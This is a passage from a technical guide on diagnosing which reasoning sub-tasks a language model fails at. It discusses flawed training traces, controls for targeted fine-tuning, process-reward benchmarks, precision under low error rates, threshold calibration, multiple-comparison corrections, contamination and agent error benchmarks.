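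Filtering by the final answer also lets bad reasoning through. In the same check, 4 of 10 and 2 of 10 traces with a right answer were fundamentally flawed. One trace counted the ways to choose four courses, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. In the cases with exactly one mathematics course, it chose one more course from three when it should have chosen two. Both choices can be made in three ways, so the total was still the correct 9.

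A model can tolerate only limited flaws in its training traces. The researchers replaced some of the correct generated traces with ones that the larger model had deliberately filled with invented formulas and false lemmas.

| Share of thoroughly flawed traces | Accuracy of Gemma-2-2B on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Training on correct traces also gave clearly better results on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number, where one mistake usually ruins the solution. Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on correct traces and 16% after training on wrong ones.

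In targeted training, the harm from a wrong step depends on what the trace is meant to teach. A multiplication error does little harm in a trace meant to teach the model how to plan a solution, but it defeats the purpose of a trace meant to teach multiplication. The risk is greater if the student generates the traces, because they will contain the errors that the training should remove. The wrong traces in *Shape of Thought* came from a larger model, so its results are weak evidence about that case. A sensible rule is to require the targeted operation to be correct in every example and to be more lenient about other steps.

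Deleting the faulty line is rarely a good repair. If we delete 12 × 2 = 46 from the solution to Julie's problem, the next line still adds 46. It is better to correct the product and have the teacher rewrite everything that depends on it, or to keep only the steps before the error.

Fine-tuning can still work when traces have another kind of gap. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) cut about 20% of the tokens from the middle of long traces before fine-tuning on them. Average accuracy over three benchmarks rose by 1 to 2 points for each of three model and dataset pairs. For the largest model, most of the gain came from AIME, again with only 30 questions. They often removed repeated checks and detours, and they chose the cuts without considering whether a step was right. In a four-line arithmetic solution, any cut may remove the operation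 that the example was meant to teach.

### Controls needed to credit the diagnosis

A model can improve after targeted training even if the diagnosis was wrong, because the new dataset may be larger, better written or easier to learn from. Three controls distinguish between these explanations.

The first is equal data size. In the MATH table, ordinary fine-tuning scored 44.8 with 7,500 examples, while the skill-targeted versions used 9,500. The row with the teacher's solutions also has 9,500 examples and a score of 45.2, so the extra examples explain little of the gain. Matching sizes can exaggerate a gain, however, if more data harms a rival method. With 5,000 examples per discipline, Pan and colleagues scored 72.1% and their strongest rival 56.2%, a gap of almost 16 points. But another rival had reached 68.1% with only 2,000, so the gap between the best results was 4 points. It is worth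 comparing methods both at the same size and at the best size for each.

The second is the same teacher, since a strong teacher's solutions can help whatever their subject. Llama scored 48.8 with new questions written from similar examples and 50.2 with STAT-Syn. Most of STAT-Syn's 6.2-point gain therefore didn't depend on the skill profile, and the remaining 1.4 points are not much more than the standard error. The teachers also may not have matched. He et al. name GPT-4o-mini as the teacher, but they report in their appendix that the stronger GPT-4o wrote the new questions for STAT-Syn. The two selection methods make a cleaner comparison because they draw on the same questions and solutions.

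The third comparison uses a false profile. The evaluator keeps the data pool, the teacher and the number of examples the same, but assigns the missing skills at random. A stricter version reverses the profile, so that the skills the model fails least often get the most examples. If the true profile raises accuracy most and the reversed one least, the diagnosis probably contributes to the gain. If the true, random and reversed profiles all raise accuracy equally, any organised set of exercises might have been enough.

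The baselines used by He and colleagues don't include a random or reversed profile. Wei and colleagues' method pairs a weak skill with a related one that the solver has mastered. When they randomised the pairing so that the second skill was unrelated, the average mathematics score fell by 1 point. This supports choosing a related skill, but it doesn't test the diagnosis, which still identified the weak skill.

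Swapping the profiles would be especially informative here because the models shared so many weaknesses. Llama would be trained on data built from Qwen's profile, and Qwen on data built from Llama's. If each improved as much as it did with its own profile, a general list of skills that small models find hard would work as well as diagnosing each model.

Results for separate sub-tasks provide another check on the diagnosis. If the evaluator trains a model only on multiplication, its accuracy should rise more on multiplication steps than on unrelated steps. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, He and colleagues report gains of more than 10% on five of the ten most frequently missing skills, with the largest improvements in the three algebra subjects. These results fit the diagnosis, but they measured each skill by final answers to whole questions. Most of those questions need several skills, so better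 algebra would also raise the score for combinatorics. Scoring individual steps, with correct inputs supplied, would show which operation had improved.

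## Checking a diagnostic and reporting it in an evaluation

A mistaken diagnosis can lead developers to spend most of a training budget on the wrong sub-task, and publishing it may give a model a reputation for a weakness it doesn't have. Before relying on a diagnostic, an evaluator should test it on traces whose errors are already known.

### Testing on known errors

The easiest test is to change a step in a correct trace and see whether the diagnostic finds the error. The planted errors also need checking, because a diagnostic that disagrees with their labels is sometimes right. In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o alter correct solutions, and volunteers who reviewed a tenth of the results judged a little over 92% of the changes valid.

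Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Hard2Verify* that planted errors may not resemble the mistakes models make naturally. A diagnostic might also respond to the style of the model that planted the errors. A simple control is to have the same model paraphrase some correct steps. If the diagnostic flags those too, it is detecting the rewriting. Regular errors, such as always adding 1, are also worth planting because information gain detects them less easily than random ones.

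Human labels cover natural errors, but experts often disagree. When Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, they discarded the solutions on which too few experts agreed, so the benchmark gives little information about the most disputed cases. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed on 96% of the error-free GSM8K solutions but only 48% of the Omni-MATH solutions with an error.

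Neither test shows whether a diagnostic can recognise an operation that the model never learned. The closest published test is probably the GSM8K experiment by Ton and colleagues, in which GPT-4 got every multiplication wrong on purpose. A stricter test would train small models from scratch on different data:

- all the operations
- all except one
- all, but with that one in only 0.1% of the examples.

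Someone who doesn't know which model is which would then run the diagnostic. It should detect that the second model lacks the withheld operation and that the first lacks nothing. Results on the third model would show whether the diagnostic can distinguish a rare operation from an absent one. Withholding an invented operation, such as looking up results in an arbitrary table, is safer than withholding one like division, which a model might still carry out by repeated subtraction. Training several copies of each model would show how often the diagnosis is wrong by chance.

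Step attribution needs other tests, such as perturbation curves, because it measures influence rather than correctness.

### What the benchmarks count as an error

Public benchmarks save evaluators the work of collecting labels, but they define errors differently from one another. The table includes OPV-Bench, built from summaries of long traces (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025, *OPV*).

| Benchmark | Material | What counts as an error |
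|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 3,400 solutions from open models, labelled by experts | The first mathematical, logical or conceptual mistake, or missing justification |
| PRMBench | 6,216 cases, mostly correct solutions that GPT-4o altered | Eight kinds of planted flaw, including redundant and circular steps |
| OPV-Bench | About 2,200 summarised solutions, labelled by experts | The first error in the summary |
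| Hard2Verify | 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, labelled by experts | Any mistake, inadequate support, or reliance on an earlier mistake |

In the 3x + 2y trace, the last line adds correctly but uses a wrong product. Hard2Verify would count that line as an error, while ProcessBench would record only the wrong product. The repeated statement that Julie has 84 pages left would be an error in PRMBench but not in ProcessBench. A diagnostic designed to find native errors would therefore lose marks on Hard2Verify for not flagging steps that only inherit an error. One that flags steps with low information gain should do relatively well on PRMBench's redundant steps.

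The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often a method correctly identifies the first error in a faulty solution, and how often it accepts a correct one. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 in 2024, which is still the highest figure in the comparison in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), though that comparison leaves out more recent frontier models. GPRM is a process reward model that reads its own earlier verdicts and the rest of the trace before it judges a step. Its 14-billion-parameter version scored 75.8 on ProcessBench and 74.6 on PRMBench, where people scored 83.8. Small differences between published scores mean little. For example, GPRM's table lists a Gemini model at 70.3 on PRMBench, while Song and colleagues report 68.8 for the same model.

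Wu and colleagues consider ProcessBench nearly saturated, because most of the long-reasoning models they tested scored above 90 at noticing that a solution contains an error. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, by contrast, cites the same benchmark as evidence that detecting process errors remains difficult (2026). Both can be right, because the best model that Wu and colleagues tested scored only about 80 when it had to name the exact step. (They calculate their scores differently from Zheng and colleagues, so 80 isn't comparable with o1-mini's 87.9.)

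Solutions by stronger models are harder to check. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 did best, with 85.8 for judging every step and 69.7 for naming the first error. The second score rose to 75.7 when the researchers asked for a verdict on every step and took the first error from those verdicts. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5 on Hard2Verify, and a 72-billion-parameter process reward model from the Qwen team fell from 78.3 to 37.3. The weaker models accepted nearly every step. These 2025 results show that a good ProcessBench score doesn't guarantee good performance on traces from frontier models, though newer models may well do better.

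The best score on OPV-Bench for locating the first error without seeing the gold answer was 74.7. It came from the model that Wu and colleagues trained on data from the same annotation project, which probably gave it an advantage. Their summaries leave out false starts and recalculations, which makes a solution easier to check but removes attempts that a sub-task diagnosis needs.

### Why most flags can be wrong

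On PRM800K, Ton and colleagues' supervisor flagged 84% of the wrong steps and 37% of the correct ones, so most of its flags would be false alarms if only one step in ten were wrong. In general, if π is the share of all steps that are wrong, the share of flagged steps that are wrong, known as the precision, is

precision = 0.84π / [0.84π + 0.37(1 − π)].

The table applies this to 1,000 steps.

| Share of steps that are wrong | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Precision |
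|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 420 | 185 | 69% |
| 16%, as in PRMBench | 134 | 311 | 30% |
| 10% | 84 | 333 | 20% |
| 2% | 17 | 363 | 4% |

A balanced test set hides the problem because it contains too few correct steps to produce many false alarms. The ProcessBench score also hides it, because the score combines separate accuracies for correct and faulty solutions and would stay the same if correct solutions outnumbered faulty ones by nine to one.

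The same problem affects much more accurate methods. *VeryTrace* (2026) reports detecting 90.3% of the errors in ProcessBench's GSM8K solutions, with a precision of 89.5%. About half of those solutions contain an error, so these figures imply that it flagged about 11% of the correct ones. If only one solution in ten contained an error, its precision would drop to about 47%.

Plain accuracy is also misleading. About 84% of PRMBench steps are correct, so a method that accepted every step would be 84% accurate. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, tested four lightweight models on 600 PRMBench items and reported step accuracies of 70% to 82%. If their sample had the usual mix of steps, all four models were less accurate than a method that accepted every step. But they correctly identified the first error 58% to 66% of the time, so they could detect some errors.

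Flags with low precision can still save work. In the 10% case, reading the 417 flagged steps would find 84 errors, compared with about 42 in the same number of randomly chosen steps. Only 16 of the 583 unflagged steps would be wrong.

Flags can also be used to estimate how often a sub-task fails:

error rate = (share flagged − 0.37) / (0.84 − 0.37).

If the supervisor flags 60% of the divisions, probably about 49% of all the divisions are wrong. This estimate is reliable only if the two rates hold for division. They may not, because some correct steps, such as swapping numbers in a list, have very little gain. The evaluator should measure both rates on labelled examples of the sub-task.

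### Resetting the threshold

When 10% of steps are wrong, half of the supervisor's flags would be right if it flagged only 9% of correct steps while still catching 84% of the wrong ones. A stricter threshold can't achieve this by itself, because it reduces false alarms but also misses more errors. A threshold that gives the best accuracy on balanced data is usually a poor choice for data with few errors.

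A combined score may not reveal a trade-off between finding errors and passing correct solutions. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a model in several rounds and tested it on ProcessBench after each. On the MATH problems, the share of errors it found rose from 67.0% to 72.6%, but the share of correct solutions it passed fell from 91.1% to 82.0%, so false alarms roughly doubled. The combined score barely changed, from 77.2 to 77.0.

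This reading assumes that "true positive" in the paper's table means an error found, although the paper's text seems to use the term the other way round. Papers often differ on this. Ton and colleagues use the term for a wrong step that the method flags, while Pandit and colleagues use it for a correct step that the method accepts.

Researchers also differ in which data they use to choose thresholds. For models that score each step numerically, Zheng and colleagues used the threshold that worked best on GSM8K, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) used the one that worked best on MATH. Each then applied its threshold to harder problems. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, instead sets a new threshold for each field using separate development data, which is the better practice for diagnosis.

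To reset a threshold, an evaluator can label a random sample of steps from the new traces, choose the threshold on half of them and measure the error rates on the other half. If 10% of steps are wrong, even 1,000 labeled steps include only about 100 wrong ones, or about 50 in each half. A detection rate of 84% measured on 50 wrong steps has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 92%. The evaluator needs to recheck the threshold whenever the tested model, the supervisor, the way traces are divided into steps or the form of the answers changes.

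### What a sub-task report should contain

A statement such as "the model is weak at division" is hard to check or act on. The table shows a more useful format. **All its numbers are invented.**

| Sub-task and input range | Steps | Accuracy with correct inputs (95% interval) | Mean information gain in bits (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 2 to 4 digits | 400 | 97% (95 to 98) | 1.1 (1.0 to 1.2) | Learned |
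| Addition, 5 or 6 digits, unequal lengths | 150 | 54% (46 to 62) | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) | Partly learned |
| Multiplication with carries | 300 | 81% (76 to 85) | 0.9 (0.8 to 1.0) | Learned, with slips |
| Division, 4 or 5 digits | 120 | 0% (0 to 3) | 0.0 (−0.1 to 0.1) | Possibly never learned |
| Rounding to the nearest ten | 9 | 67% (35 to 88) | 0.2 (−0.5 to 0.9) | Too few steps to judge |

Combining the two rows for addition would give an accuracy of 85% and hide the model's difficulty with long numbers. Measuring accuracy with correct inputs avoids counting a wrong product as an addition error. For comparison, the report should also give the gain for correct steps of the same kind, from another model if necessary.

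The intervals for accuracy treat each step as independent, which is reasonable if every step comes from a different question. If several steps come from the same question, their errors may be related, which would make the intervals too narrow. The evaluator can instead draw the same number of whole questions at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the score. The middle 95% of the scores from 1,000 such draws gives a more realistic interval.

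The report should explain how the evaluator divided the traces, who or what labelled the steps, and how often two labellers agreed on each sub-task. It should include the full prompts, with any worked examples. If it flags individual steps, it should give the threshold and the detection and false positive rates measured on the same kind of data. It should also give the number of steps the evaluator left out because they had no clear label.

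### Testing many sub-tasks at once

If a model has no particular weakness, an evaluator who runs independent tests on 20 sub-tasks at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. With the 117 MATH skills that GPT-4 named in the study by Didolkar and colleagues, about six would look weak by chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 sub-tasks and a significance level of 0.05, a result counts only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme when nothing is wrong) is 0.0025 or less. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it can miss real weaknesses.

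The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported weaknesses, here to 5%. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p_k ≤ 0.05k/m.

The first k results then count as significant. Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.006, 0.02 and 0.04. Their limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125. If none of the larger p-values meets its limit, the first three sub-tasks count as weak, whereas the Bonferroni correction would keep only the first. The procedure assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

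Correcting for multiple comparisons can change whether a result counts as significant. Ling and colleagues tested whether giving a model the correct answer helped it to check steps, using four models and three categories of error. One of the 12 comparisons was significant, with a p-value of 0.012. If that value is uncorrected, it is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0042, and 12 independent tests would produce at least one value that low by chance about 13% of the time. Ling and colleagues rightly give the result little weight, partly because the effect was very small.

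Corrections should cover every sub-task the evaluator examined, including those that didn't make it into the report.

### Questions the model has seen before

A question is contaminated if it or its answer was in a model's training data. If the tested model was trained on either one, it may recall a correct step that it couldn't have worked out, and its accuracy will look too high.

A learned sub-task can look unlearned if the supervisor has seen the question. If the supervisor gives the gold answer a log-probability of −0.1 bits before it reads any steps, the whole trace can add at most 0.1 bits, because a log-probability can't rise above zero. A sub-task that appears mainly in well-known questions could therefore seem to contribute nothing.

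Contamination also affects the benchmarks for step scorers. PRMBench uses solutions from PRM800K. Many process reward models were trained on that dataset, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes them from its PRMBench results. Before training their own model on PRM800K, Zheng and colleagues removed the problems that also appear in ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues chose recent competition problems, most of which ask for a proof and so have no short answer to memorise.

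In arithmetic, the evaluator can change the numbers and compute the new gold answers with a calculator. If accuracy falls on new numbers of the same size, memorization probably explains some of the earlier success. Likewise, if the supervisor can predict the original answers without a trace but not the new ones, the evaluator should leave the original questions out of the gain estimates.

### Beyond mathematics

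Errors are harder to diagnose in agents, models that carry out tasks over many actions. Agent Error Bench contains failed attempts at household tasks in a simulated world (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and questions for a general assistant (GAIA). A method has to find the earliest error and, in a stricter version, also name the agent module where it arose. The table shows averages reported by Zhang and colleagues.

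| Method | Earliest error found | Earliest error and module found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, asked directly | 28% | 10% |
| AgentDebug, a debugging method that uses GPT-4.1 | 45% | 31% |
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters | 54% | 39% |

GPRM was trained on mathematics, with no special preparation for agents, so this is encouraging evidence that error detection can transfer. But it missed nearly half of the earliest errors. When GPRM also had to name the module, its score fell from 67% to 51% on GAIA and from 51% to 29% on WebShop. A module is a broader category than a sub-task, so even a correct module label may not show which operation the agent needs to practise.

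Including later steps in GPRM's input seems to help it locate the first error. A version without them placed the first error at the wrong step in 37.6% of cases, compared with 15.7% with them. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to exploratory steps that look wrong at first but prove useful. In sub-task diagnosis, however, using later steps could hide a failure. If an agent enters the wrong date in a form and corrects it three actions later, the first entry should still count as an error.

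In other fields, the error types in existing benchmarks are a reasonable starting point for a list of sub-tasks. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) groups errors by reasoning pattern, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* describes a benchmark for web agents that covers clicks, form entries and navigation. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) covers errors in reasoning from recordings, such as misrecognising speech, reporting a sound that isn't there or getting the timing of events wrong. These errors can't always be found by reading the trace, because the text doesn't show what is in the recording. Medical traces have a similar problem, so *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* checked their facts against textbooks.

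Gold answers may also be missing. For an agent, the final state of the environment can sometimes replace them, such as whether the right item is in the shopping basket. A treatment plan or a legal argument may have several acceptable versions, so no single text can serve as the gold answer. It is then better to have people or a language model judge the steps directly.

Language-model judges don't always need the gold answer. On OPV-Bench, providing it raised the score of Wu and colleagues' own model from 74.7 to 79.1, but on ProcessBench it made little difference to that model and slightly lowered the scores of several others. Most of these comparisons come from mathematics, where a judge can often work out the answer itself. In medicine or law, the evaluator should first compare the judge's verdicts with those of experts on a sample of traces.
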